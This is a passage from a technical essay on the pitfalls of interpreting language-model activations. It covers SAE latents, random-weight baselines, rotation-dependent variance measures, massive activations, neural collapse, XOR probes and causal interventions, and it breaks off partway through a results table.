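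Only 30% of latents were shared between SAEs trained with different seeds on Llama 3 8B, which had 131,000 latents each. The figure was 42% for the much smaller Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 latents. Across nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its nearest partner in another SAE responded to fragments of words.

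These figures depend on the type and size of SAE. Smaller dictionaries overlapped more, and so did SAEs trained with an older sparsity penalty. Earlier studies of GPT-2 that used smaller SAEs with this penalty found that more than 90% of latents were shared.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, argue that the instability matters less than it seems. In their experiments, the stable latents contributed most to reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface forms. They also found that unstable latents can reflect a subspace that every SAE finds but divides up differently. For example, suppose two SAEs each cover the same three-dimensional subspace with three perpendicular latents. If one set is rotated so that no latent has a cosine above 0.67 with any latent in the other, none would count as shared,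 even though both sets cover the same information.

An analyst who finds a category in one latent should look for it again in an SAE trained with another seed. If the second SAE has no matching latent, a group of its latents may still detect the category. Similarly, the NETtalk networks had the same clustering tree even though their individual units didn't match.

### Networks that have learned nothing

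Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of them with random weights. A language model described each sampled latent, then used the description to judge whether the marked words in a passage activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random versions. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced each token's input with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

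A likely reason is that the same input leads to similar activations even without training, which is how Kolen explained clusters in untrained networks. An SAE can then learn a latent for a single token, and such latents are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each latent. Latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in the trained models, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, but not in the random models.

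Other evidence is more favourable to SAEs. Heap and colleagues cite work by Bricken and colleagues in which description scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones, and they found a gap in their own smallest models too. They also cite a study of chess models in which SAEs found far more meaningful structure after training. Heap and colleagues accept that some latents reflect learning, but their result shows that a high average description score is not enough evidence of learned concepts.

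Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison into a significance test. They repeat the analysis on many copies of the model with random weights and calculate the p-value as for shuffled labels, with the random copies replacing the shuffles. They tried the test on BERT with 1,000 film reviews and 20 random copies. Probes for positive or negative sentiment beat guessing at every layer but did not significantly beat the random copies at any layer. With 20 copies, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or 0.048, so even one random copy that did as well would make a layer fail the test. The probes' advantage over the random copies tended to grow in later layers, and a larger experiment might confirm it. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers.

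BERT's activations can contain information about sentiment even if they fail this test, because words such as "awful" reveal sentiment and a random network preserves much of the information about which words are present. An analyst needs the random baseline to claim that the model has learned a category, but not to build a working detector. Randomising all the weights tests whether training contributed at all, while keeping the trained word embeddings and randomising the later layers tests what those layers add.

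Méloux and colleagues call passing such a test a very low bar. They think the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations often fit the same activations equally well, so they want researchers to report how uncertain an explanation is. A group can also pass every test here without the model using it.

### A checklist

The cheaper checks come first, so that an artefact costs as little work as possible.

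1. Set aside test examples from documents and templates that don't appear in the training data.
2. Repeat the whole analysis with shuffled labels, including any choice of layer or latent.
3. Train a classifier on word counts and length, and compare its score with the probe's.
4. Test on matched prompts or on the exceptions to any suspected confound. Otherwise, shuffle labels within groups that share it.
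5. For a neural probe, run a control task and reduce the probe's size until selectivity stops improving or real accuracy falls.
6. For clusters, compare several samples and a single Gaussian, and use a selective test for any p-value.
7. For SAE latents, look for the same category in an SAE trained from another seed.
8. Before claiming that the model learned the groups, repeat the analysis on at least 19 random copies, the fewest that can give a p-value of 0.05.

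## How do learned features break the comparison with classical measurements?

Lewontin and Edwards disagreed about genes, which have four convenient properties that a language model's features can lack. Genes exist before anyone measures them, they vary on comparable scales, distant ones are nearly independent within a population, and nobody shaped them to tell populations apart. In a language model, an analyst can define the features along different axes, a few features may have values hundreds of times larger than the rest, and all of them depend on the same text. Training may also have created a feature because it captures the distinction the analyst wants to measure.

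### One strong feature or 4,096 weak ones

In the earlier worked example, two groups differ by 0.1 standard deviations on each of 4,096 independent coordinates, and each coordinate has 0.25% of its variance between the groups. Suppose the analyst rotates the axes so that one of them runs along the line joining the group means. The whole difference now falls on that axis. The means are 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4 standard deviations apart on it, so its between-group share of variance is

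6.4² / (6.4² + 4) = 91%

The other 4,095 features have a share of zero. The activations haven't changed, but a single feature now separates the groups with an error of 0.07%. The average share, the kind of figure Lewontin reported for genes, has fallen from 0.25% to 0.02%.

The Mahalanobis distance stays the same. If R is the rotation, then x becomes Rx, μ becomes Rμ and the covariance C becomes RCRᵀ. The rotations cancel:

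(Rx − Rμ)ᵀ(RCRᵀ)⁻¹(Rx − Rμ) = (x − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(x − μ)

The same cancellation works for any invertible matrix, so stretching the axes makes no difference either. Other methods are less robust:

| Result | Changes if the axes rotate | Changes if each axis is rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance or t-statistic of each feature | Yes | No |
| Variance screening, k-sparse probes | Yes | Yes |
| Difference-of-means probe, PCA, k-means | No | Yes |
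| LDA, Hotelling's T², Mahalanobis distance | No | No |

Whether any single feature shows the difference therefore depends on the choice of axes as well as on the groups. A geneticist has a reason to treat the axes as fixed, because a weighted sum of 4,096 genes isn't a gene, but the residual stream's axes are mostly arbitrary. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains that every part of a transformer reads from the stream and writes to it through a matrix of weights. Rotating the stream and building the opposite rotation into those matrices would produce a model with the same outputs and completely different coordinates.

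If the axes are arbitrary, we should expect weak differences on every coordinate. Suppose a model represents a distinction along one direction, and the groups are 6.4 standard deviations apart on it. A random axis typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with that direction, so the groups are about 0.1 standard deviations apart on that axis. Even on the best of 4,096 such axes, the gap would be about 0.4. Weak differences across many coordinates are therefore no evidence that the model itself spreads the distinction over many directions.

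### Why some axes matter anyway

Neurons are different because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, so the result depends on the choice of axes. For example, the function that sets negative values to zero turns the point (1, −1) into (1, 0), which has length 1. If we first rotate the point by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the function doesn't change, so the length is 1.41.

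Singh (2026) proves in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that this happens with every nonlinear function of this kind. To see why for two coordinates, suppose φ acts on each coordinate separately, and rotating before φ always gives the same result as rotating after it. Rotation leaves the origin fixed, so φ(0) must be 0. Rotating the point (a, 0) by an angle θ gives a first coordinate of a cos θ, so φ(a cos θ) must equal φ(a) cos θ. As θ varies, a cos θ takes every value from −a to a, so φ is proportional to its input over that range. Since a can be as large as we like, φ is linear.

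Some coordinates of the residual stream stand out from the rest, even though no such function acts on it. In a model with 200 million parameters, Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values. They also measured kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and so should the coordinates of an activation if the model uses directions unrelated to the axes. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and a random rotation brought it down to almost exactly 3.

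The extreme values persisted when Elhage and colleagues changed the normalisation step, which rescales each activation before it enters a layer. They replaced the usual version, the obvious suspect because it treats coordinates separately, with one that ignores the axes. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) likewise reports extreme values with every normalisation layer it compared in standard transformers. Elhage and colleagues also trained models with random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models did as well as the original, which suggests that rounding errors, another candidate, are an unlikely cause and shows that transformers can work well without preferred axes in the stream.

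That left Adam, the usual training algorithm. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Adam also divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Suppose the gradient is 3 for one weight and 0.3 for another. Gradient descent moves the first weight ten times as far, while Adam's first step moves both the same distance. If we rotate the axes so that the whole gradient lies along one of them, Adam moves only along that axis, which is a different direction from before.

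Later experiments confirmed the suspicion. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model twice. With Adam, the kurtosis of its activations rose more than 100 above the bell-curve value. With gradient descent it stayed at the bell-curve value, but training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, got a kurtosis of 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp, which also rescales each weight's step, and about 3 with gradient descent. They then ran Adam on rotated gradients, which removed the extreme coordinates without making the model worse. Singh started two copies of a model from attention weights that were rotated versions of each other and computed the same function. Under Adam, the copies diverged at the first step, and by the end of training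 their combined query and key weights differed by 56%.

Adam does benefit from the standard axes in some cases. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that Adam trained a transformer less well after all the weights were randomly rotated together, and that rotating them only within layers did less harm. This is compatible with the other results, since rotating the residual stream alone mixes the weights much less.

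None of this shows that meaningful categories line up with the residual stream's coordinates. Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates take extreme values whatever the text, and they suspect that these coordinates are meaningless by-products of Adam. So there is reason to examine individual neurons, but much less reason to examine individual residual-stream coordinates. SAE latents are also axes, but they are learned in a separate round of training, and a different seed gives a partly different set.

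### A few enormous values

If we code a gene's two forms as 0 and 1, its variance can't exceed 0.25, so no gene can dominate the others, but the variance of an activation coordinate has no such limit. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) examined four models with 768 coordinates each, including BERT and GPT-2. In later layers, between one and five coordinates dominated the cosine similarity between tokens. The most extreme case was XLNet's last layer, where one coordinate averaged 180 while the others averaged about 0 with a standard deviation of 0.77. When a single coordinate was removed from BERT's second-to-last layer, the new similarities explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones.

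These coordinates mattered much less to the models' predictions. Setting them to zero barely changed the output of GPT-2 or XLNet, and their values mostly tracked full stops and the first position in the text. Clustering by cosine similarity would have produced groups based on punctuation and position.

Current models have the same problem on a larger scale. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the middle layers of ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The first principal component alone held 70% to 99.9% of the variance. The cause is massive activations, which are huge values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. SAEs reconstruct this component almost perfectly, which hides their errors elsewhere. If *w* is the component's share of the variance, then approximately

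unexplained share of the remaining variance = reported unexplained share / (1 − *w*)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. The same arithmetic applies to clustering. When *w* is 99.9%, a property that accounts for a tenth of the remaining variance accounts for only 0.01% of the total, so k-means with two clusters would most likely just separate the tokens with massive activations from the rest.

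Such a cluster would be real, but it would carry little information about the text. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), a few early MLP blocks produce the massive values, which persist because later layers only add to the stream. Normalisation then turns the affected tokens into almost the same vector, whatever the words are, and some attention heads attend to these tokens by default. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) describes how large values also control how strongly normalisation shrinks the other coordinates. For instance, if 4,095 coordinates have a typical size of 1 and the last is 1,000, the root mean square is about 16, so dividing by it makes the other values about 16 times smaller.

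The right fix depends on the type of extreme value. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) separates moderate outliers, which consistently affect the same coordinates, from extreme spikes, which are rare.

| Problem | Repair | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A coordinate is far from zero at every token | Subtract the mean | A coordinate with a large variance still dominates |
| A coordinate varies far more than the others | Divide by its standard deviation | Coordinates that are pure noise gain influence |
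| A few tokens have huge values | Remove those tokens | The analysis no longer covers them |
| One direction dominates | Remove the first principal component | Any group difference along it disappears too |

For the older models, dividing by the standard deviation was the most reliable correction. Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosine similarities with people's ratings of how similar words are, and found that standardising the coordinates improved the match in nearly every layer. Subtracting the mean alone failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the extreme coordinates also had very high variance.

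Standardising works less well for rare spikes. Suppose a coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 at ordinary tokens but a value of 1,000 at 0.8% of tokens. Its overall standard deviation is then about 89, so after standardising, it varies by only about 0.01 across ordinary tokens and contributes almost nothing to the distances between them. Standardising also relies on the extreme values being confined to a few coordinates, which is the effect of Adam described above. Rotating the model would spread the excess over all the coordinates, and dividing each by its standard deviation would hardly help.

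Removing the affected tokens can be very effective. Dropping the first token of each text reduced the first component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share was still 99.7% afterwards, because massive activations also occur at other positions. For the Qwen Team's SAEs, Delisle and Tan removed activations more than 5, 10 or 20 times the median length. Each cutoff removed only about 0.8% of activations in the layers they tested. Before removal, the error outside the first component was 92 to 220 times the reported error. Afterwards, the two were almost equal.

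The first component also explains some of the instability of SAEs, because an SAE can represent it with many different sets of latents, and each seed produces a different set. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no match in an SAE trained from another seed. When Delisle and Tan removed the component before training, the share of top-50 latents with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Even then, only 44–68% of all latents in the dictionaries had a match, so massive activations explain the instability of the most important latents but not of SAEs in general.

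### More features without more information

Each gene in Edwards's example has its own chance variation, which is why errors shrink as the geneticist adds genes. In a language model, the number of features is a much weaker guide to how well groups can be separated. If an analyst copied each of the 4,096 coordinates ten times, the formula δ√*d* would give a separation of 20 standard deviations instead of 6.4, although the copies contain nothing new. The 65,000 latents of an SAE aren't copies, but the SAE computes them all from the same 4,096 coordinates, so no rule based on the latents can beat the best possible rule based on the activation.

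An analyst can remove correlations by using the principal components of the within-group noise as axes and rescaling each to a standard deviation of 1. If δⱼ is the gap between the group means on axis j, the separation is then

separation² = δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²

This equals the squared Mahalanobis distance between the means. It shows exactly how weak differences accumulate, without assuming that the original features were independent, but it again requires estimating the covariance.

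The noise also has a different source. A brain scanner gives slightly different readings when a volunteer sees the same picture twice, whereas a language model gives the same activation for the same text, apart from rounding. All the spread within a group therefore comes from the texts the analyst chose. Geneticists also choose whom to sample, but an analyst studying a language model can write the texts and so control how much they vary. For example, 1,000 sentences about France that follow one template will vary much less than 1,000 sentences from newspapers. Halving the spread in every direction doubles the separation, even if the model represents France and Spain exactly as before.

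### Distinctions that training rewards

Nothing in Edwards's example pushes the genes to separate the two populations. Training can do that to activations. The clearest case is neural collapse, which researchers first observed in image classifiers that continued training long after they had stopped making errors on the training examples. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list its four signs in the last layer before the output:

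1. The activations of each class shrink towards the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, have equal lengths and equal angles between them, as far apart as possible.
3. The output weights for each class line up with its mean.
4. The network in effect assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

With two classes, the means end up on opposite sides of the centre, and nearly all the variance is between the classes, along the line joining their means. Training has then had the same effect as the rotation in the worked example, and has also removed the noise. In such a network, the classical picture of many weak features is wrong for the classes the network was trained to separate.

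Neural collapse normally requires few classes, equal numbers of examples per class, unambiguous labels and very long training. Next-token prediction meets none of these conditions. Wu and Papyan trained small models on children's stories containing 29,233 distinct tokens, treating each possible next token as a class. The models' activations had at most 1,024 coordinates, too few for that many equally spaced class means. Some tokens were far more common than others. The labels were also ambiguous. More than half the sequences began "Once upon a time", but only three quarters of these continued with a comma.

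Larger and longer-trained models still showed partial movement towards collapse. Their activations for each next token varied less relative to the distances between tokens, and the mean activations were more evenly spread, but the output weights did not line up better with those means.

Some of this trend may come from how Wu and Papyan measured it. The natural ratio divides the variance within classes by the squared distance between their means. Wu and Papyan divided by that squared distance a second time, to give more weight to classes that are hard to tell apart. Doubling every activation leaves the natural ratio unchanged but cuts their version to a quarter, so a model with larger activations can appear more collapsed. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) reports that this measure produced a false trend with model size in an earlier version of the same work. Not all of Wu and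 Papyan's other measures have this problem. For example, the nearest class mean to an activation matched the model's own prediction more often in larger models.

Abrahao also shows that the average cosine between class means, a popular sign of collapse, is not evidence of it. If *K* class means have equal lengths after centring, their average cosine is always −1/(*K* − 1), the value for perfectly spaced means, because centred vectors add up to zero. Centred random vectors of equal length would give the same average, so an analyst has to check whether the individual cosines are equal.

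To measure collapse in larger models, Abrahao took activations from 14 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and sorted them by the next token in the text. Abrahao then grouped the next tokens into ten broad categories, such as similar function words, by running k-means on their average activations. In 13 of the models, 79% to 91% of the variance was between different contexts for the same next token. The categories accounted for only 4% to 12%, with no consistent trend as models grew. In GPT-2 XL, which has unusual geometry, they accounted for 28%.

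There is a good reason for activations to keep varying. Suppose a category contains just two tokens, and the right choice depends on the context. The model computes the odds from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, so if the odds change, the activation must change too. Abrahao turns this into a lower limit on the variance *V* of the activations in the category:

*V* ≥ 16*q*(1 − *q*)*I* / *R*²

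Here *q* is the average probability of one of the tokens, *I* is how much information the context gives about the choice, and *R* is the greatest allowed length of the difference between the two tokens' output weights. Complete collapse would mean *V* = 0, which is impossible if the context gives any information about the choice. The result covers only pairs of tokens. The lower limit is also loose, since in 286 pairs from four models, the variance that most directly determines the odds was typically 21 times that limit.

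The between-category share also changes during training. In the Pythia models, it peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand steps, fell to between 5% and 7% by mid-training, and then partly recovered in four of the six sizes. A language model's share can fall by more than half between two checkpoints of one training run while its predictions keep improving, whereas Lewontin's estimate for human populations has barely changed despite fifty years of better data.

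These studies define classes by the next token, but most groups that interest an analyst are not defined that way. Next-token training does not directly reward a model for collapsing all sentences about France to a point. But further training on a specific task can directly reward a distinction. When Doimo and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice questions, large clusters formed around the answer letters.

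### Equal accuracy, unequal variance

When a distinction accounts for only a small share of the variance in a model's activations, the model might hardly represent it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) tested this by training networks on tasks where the required computation was known. In the simplest experiment, a small network received 32 zeros and ones and had to determine two unrelated things. The easy one was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to do both perfectly on new examples.

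*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the last layer before the answers, the easy answer explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two distinct clusters, one for each easy answer, with the hard answers mixed together in both. With only those two components, the network still answered the easy question perfectly but could only guess at the hard one. It needed at least four components to do better than chance on the hard question.

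The 5% was enough because accuracy depends on the spread along the direction for the hard answer, not on the variance in other directions. With a tenth of the variance, the two hard answers are about a third as far apart as the easy ones, but a linear rule can still separate them perfectly if there is little noise along that direction. Clustering groups the data by the easy answer instead, just as it grouped by the strongest property in the earlier colour example.

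Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. The network learned the easy answer almost at once, and that answer's share of the variance kept growing long after the network had learned to compute it accurately. Training on the hard question first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The rest of the imbalance arises because a network can compute a nonlinear answer in several ways. For example, it can work out whether exactly one of two inputs is on by checking "either but not both", or by checking "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". These methods produce different activations, so some of the variance comes from intermediate steps. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard question first and also counted the variance explained by all patterns of its four inputs.

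Rare properties also explained less variance than common ones. Some of that difference follows from how variance is calculated, since a yes-or-no property that is true 10% of the time has 36% of the variance of one that is true half the time. In transformers, answers tended to explain more variance when they came earlier in the output or had more possible values.

The direction of the bias varies. ResNets, a type of image network, represented shape more strongly than colour in pictures of single objects, although they learned colour first. Small networks trained with Adam and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, ended with a slight bias towards the hard answer. The models were small and the tasks artificial, so the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to large language models. But the experiments show that variance is an unreliable guide to how well a network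 computes something, because accuracy was equal by design.

SAEs may have the same problem. Lampinen and colleagues point out that SAE training minimises squared error, so it favours high-variance properties and may miss a weakly represented one that the model uses all the time. The problem also affects comparisons between models. In their experiments, two networks that both answered hard questions could look less similar to each other than to a network that answered only easy ones.

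### Judging groups by the traits that define them

Lewontin saw that the choice of traits can bias a comparison between groups. If a researcher sorts people by skin colour and then measures how much the groups differ in skin colour, the result will exaggerate how much they differ in general. Novembre explains that the new data on blood groups and proteins were valuable because nobody had used those traits to define races.

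An analyst makes the same mistake by fitting a direction to labelled activations and then measuring the group difference along it on those activations. Suppose 400 activations have 4,096 independent coordinates and random labels, so there is no real group difference. The difference between the group means on each coordinate has a standard error of 0.1, so the two sample means are about 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4 standard deviations apart. Along the line joining them, about 91% of the variance is between the groups, the same share as along the rotated axis, where the difference was real. On new activations, the share along this line would be close to zero.

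Clustering has a similar effect, as the k-means split of pure noise showed. Abrahao's 4% to 12% is therefore a generous figure for ten categories, although dividing the tokens by part of speech gave broadly similar results. Earlier work reported that k-means categories were hundreds of times better separated than random ones. Abrahao repeated the comparison on artificial clouds of points with the same covariance but no linguistic content, and their separation came within a factor of 1.1 to 1.75 of that of the real data. This null is strict because the categories themselves contribute to the covariance, but it removes most of the apparent effect.

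The choice of test concepts can also be circular. AxBench, for example, took its concepts from descriptions of SAE latents. An analyst can avoid this by writing down the categories before looking at the dictionary.

New examples don't help if the model learned the distinction from labels. Rumbelow found that harmful requests were much better separated from harmless ones after instruction tuning. If the tuning rewarded models for refusing harmful requests, their activations are not independent of the categories they separate, just as skin colour is not independent of race. The separation is good evidence that the tuned model distinguishes the requests, which is all an engineer needs to build a monitor, but it is poor evidence that the two kinds differ greatly in other respects. To show that, an analyst would need features that the labels didn't shape, such as those of the model before tuning.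 Even those are less independent than blood groups were, because the model learned them from text by people who already use many of the same categories.

### Which parts of the classical argument survive

Edwards's central point, that many weak differences can add up to an accurate classification, applies fully to language model activations. The sum of squared gaps captures this without assuming that the features are independent or on the same scale. If anything, the point matters more for the residual stream than for genes, because the residual stream's axes are arbitrary, so even a single strong direction looks weak on every coordinate.

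Lewontin's question about the typical gene is harder to transfer. A genome has a set of genes to average over, but the residual stream has no equivalent set. The average share in the residual stream was 0.25% on one set of axes and 0.02% on another, and an average over SAE latents would depend on the dictionary. Neurons come closest to a natural set because the model's nonlinearities act on each one separately, but an average over neurons would still depend on what training rewarded and in what order.

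Edwards's claim that more features bring fewer errors holds only while the features add information. A geneticist can get more information by sequencing another thousand sites, but an analyst who has already recorded the whole activation can't get more from it by defining new directions. Labelled examples will help the analyst find the best direction, and activations from other tokens or layers may add information.

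Novembre quotes a warning from a 1960 textbook by Lewontin, George Gaylord Simpson and Anne Roe that no two real populations have exactly equal means. With enough measurements, a researcher can therefore always establish a difference, and has to decide which differences are too small to matter. With thousands of coordinates and unlimited text, almost any two sets of sentences will differ significantly. An analyst can judge whether the difference is large from a good classifier's error rate on new examples, provided they also report which texts it was tested on. The per-feature share can't settle this because it changes with the axes.

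## Does the model use the groups that an analysis finds?

A probe's error rate on new examples measures how well activations separate two groups, but not whether the rest of the model uses the difference. Suppose a later part of the model computes its output as a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, and the direction that separates French from English prompts is perpendicular to those weights. Moving an activation along that direction then has no effect on that part's output, however accurate the probe is. To find out whether a model uses a group, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

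### Reading the exclusive-or of unrelated properties

The exclusive-or (XOR) of two yes-or-no properties is true when exactly one of them is true. If each property shifts the activation by a fixed amount in its own direction, the four combinations form the corners of a parallelogram. No straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other, so a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, an accuracy of 75% if the combinations are equally common.

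Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, found that language models didn't run into this limit, although Marks had expected them to. The data were 3,000 true and false statements about city locations, each prefixed with "Alice:" or "Bob:" and half containing "not". In layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, linear probes detected almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. They still did after Marks made "not" itself undetectable to a linear probe by subtracting separate means from the activations for statements with and without it.

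It is hard to see why a model would need this information. One reply suggested that combining other properties with "not" could be useful, since negation reverses the truth of a statement. This explanation is less convincing for Marks's other example, the XOR of whether a text ends in "true" or "false" and whether the next word is "banana" or "shed". The effect also isn't universal. When another researcher tested a different model, probes for the XOR of "Alice" and the sentiment of a product review reached at most 75% accuracy, although probes for each property alone exceeded 90%.

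Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, offers an explanation based on a small trained network. The network received 100 yes-or-no inputs, of which three were true at a time, and had to report for every pair whether both were true. It had 1,000 neurons for 4,950 pairs. Training didn't assign neurons to particular pairs but made every neuron contribute to every output. Each neuron gave each input a weight of roughly 0.1 or −0.25, in no apparent pattern, so for any pair of inputs there are four classes of neuron. Ignoring the other 98 inputs, which add noise that mostly averages out, the neurons respond as follows:

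| Inputs that are true | A: both weights positive | B₁: only the first positive | B₂: only the second positive | C: both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two different weighted sums of the same four columns give two different answers:

both true = 4(A − B₁ − B₂ + C)

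exactly one true = 6.7(B₁ + B₂ − 2C)

The network was trained to compute only the first sum, but a probe can read the second from the same neurons, so the XOR is readable even though the network certainly doesn't use it. In *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND*, Newgas suggests that unrelated properties that share neurons could become readable together in the same way, but acknowledges that there is no solid example of such a circuit in a real language model.

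Unused XORs could also make probes less reliable. Suppose an analyst trains a probe for true statements only on texts about geography. In those texts, a statement is true whenever the XOR of "true" and "about geography" is false, so the probe will use both the "true" direction and the XOR direction. In texts on other subjects, the relationship reverses. If the two directions carry equal variance, their contributions cancel and the probe does no better than chance. If the XOR direction has a quarter of the variance, the gap between the probe's scores for true and false statements shrinks by 40%, and the probe may still work.

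The XOR directions seem to be weaker. In Marks's data, "not" and "Alice" appeared along the first and third principal components, while their XOR appeared only from about the sixth. In the table above, the weights for reading the XOR add up to 26.7, compared with 13.3 for reading one input alone, so a penalty on large weights would favour the simpler property. Newgas notes that other settings can reverse this. A probe for truth trained on the "Alice" statements worked well on the "Bob" statements, but probes transferred less well between statements with and without "not".

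The number of coordinates also limits how many XORs probes can read. *N* properties have about 2ᴺ possible XORs, counting those of three or more properties, and one reply to Marks proved that reading all of them takes at least about 2^(*N*/2) coordinates. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 coordinates, so probes could read all the XORs of at most 24 properties.

### Using information that no probe can read

The opposite can happen too. Lampinen and colleagues illustrate it with homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

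A simple scheme hides each number by adding a secret number to it and keeping the last two digits. If the secrets are 37 and 91, then 20 becomes 57 and 30 becomes 21. A computer that sees only the encrypted numbers adds them to get 78. Someone who knows the secrets subtracts their total, 128, keeps the last two digits and gets the correct answer, 50. If the secrets are random and new each time, the encrypted versions of 20 and 30 have the same distribution, so no probe or clustering method could tell them apart without the secrets. Real homomorphic schemes are far more complicated and allow other calculations besides addition.

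The example of homomorphic encryption proves that a system can use a distinction in its calculations even if its activity shows no groups. It doesn't suggest that language models encrypt their activations. Lampinen and colleagues point out that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, which may hint at why trained networks tend to use simpler formats.

### Erasing, swapping and moving

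The most direct test is to erase the group difference. If u is a direction of length 1 and *m* is the average projection onto it, the analyst replaces each activation x with

x′ = x − (uᵀx − *m*)u

Erasing a direction u gives every activation the same projection onto u. If u is the direction between the group means, erasing it makes the means equal, so no linear probe has a lower expected loss than a constant guess. The analyst then measures how much the model's behaviour changes and compares this with the effect of erasing random directions.

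If erasing a direction changes the model's output a lot, something along that direction matters, but it might not be the group. For example, if the French prompts are also more formal, erasing the difference of means removes some information about formality too. If the output doesn't change, the model may not use the group, or it may rely on another copy of the same information, such as one at a different token or in a nonlinear pattern.

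Swapping makes a more specific prediction. The analyst runs two inputs through the model and transfers only the part of the activation that supposedly encodes the group:

x′ = x + P(y − x)

Here x and y are the activations for the two inputs, and P projects onto the chosen directions. Suppose these directions encode a city's continent, and that x comes from a prompt about Paris and y from one about Tokyo. After the swap, the model should output Asia as Paris's continent but still output French as its language. Success on many new pairs is stronger evidence than a change after erasure, because the analyst predicted both what would change and what would stay the same.

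The third test moves an activation towards the centroid μ of a cluster:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ

At α = 0 the activation is unchanged, and at α = 1 the centroid replaces it. If the output takes on the cluster's theme, later layers respond to that location. This is weaker evidence about the group itself, because moving the activation changes every property in which it differs from the centroid.

Lampinen and colleagues identify two limits that apply to all these tests. Researchers usually use PCA, regression or clustering to choose what to change, so they don't test properties that those methods missed. A strong intervention can also hide other causes. Suppose the language of a model's reply depends on both the language of the question and the user's country. A large enough change to the model's representation of one could determine the reply's language by itself, and the analyst might conclude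 that the other has no effect.

### Activations the model never produces

An intervention can also give the expected result for the wrong reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant et al., 2025) found that many kinds of intervention create activations unlike those the model normally produces. The difference is harmless if later layers ignore it. But it can also activate hidden pathways, which produce the expected output through a mechanism the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs.

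A two-coordinate example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for French prompts and −1 for English ones, the second is 0 for every ordinary prompt, and the output depends only on the second. The model therefore doesn't use the language of the prompt. Projecting activations onto the diagonal direction (1, 1) still separates the languages perfectly. If an analyst replaces an English activation's value along this diagonal with the French value, the activation moves from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate is now 1, and the analyst wrongly concludes that the model uses the language. Swapping only the first coordinate would have produced (1, 0), an ordinary French activation, and left the output unchanged.

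The error is obvious here because we know how the output depends on each coordinate. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that researchers don't know which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason. They can check whether an altered activation lies far from ordinary ones, but distance alone doesn't distinguish harmless changes from misleading ones. If the example had a third coordinate that no later layer used, changing it could move the activation just as far without affecting the output. Researchers disagree about how often misleading cases arise in practice.

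Centroids need particular care because the average of several activations may be an activation that the model never produces, as Rumbelow notes. For example, the activations for the seven days of the week form a ring, and their average would lie near the middle, away from all of them.

### Isolating a continent or an answer's position

Shafran and colleagues used a benchmark of swaps to test their mixtures of factor analysers, which describe each region of activation space by a centroid and a few directions of variation. Some tasks involve a place's continent, language or country. Another involves the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. The scores are percentages:

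| Model and property | PCA | SAE | Mixture | Coordinate mask | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
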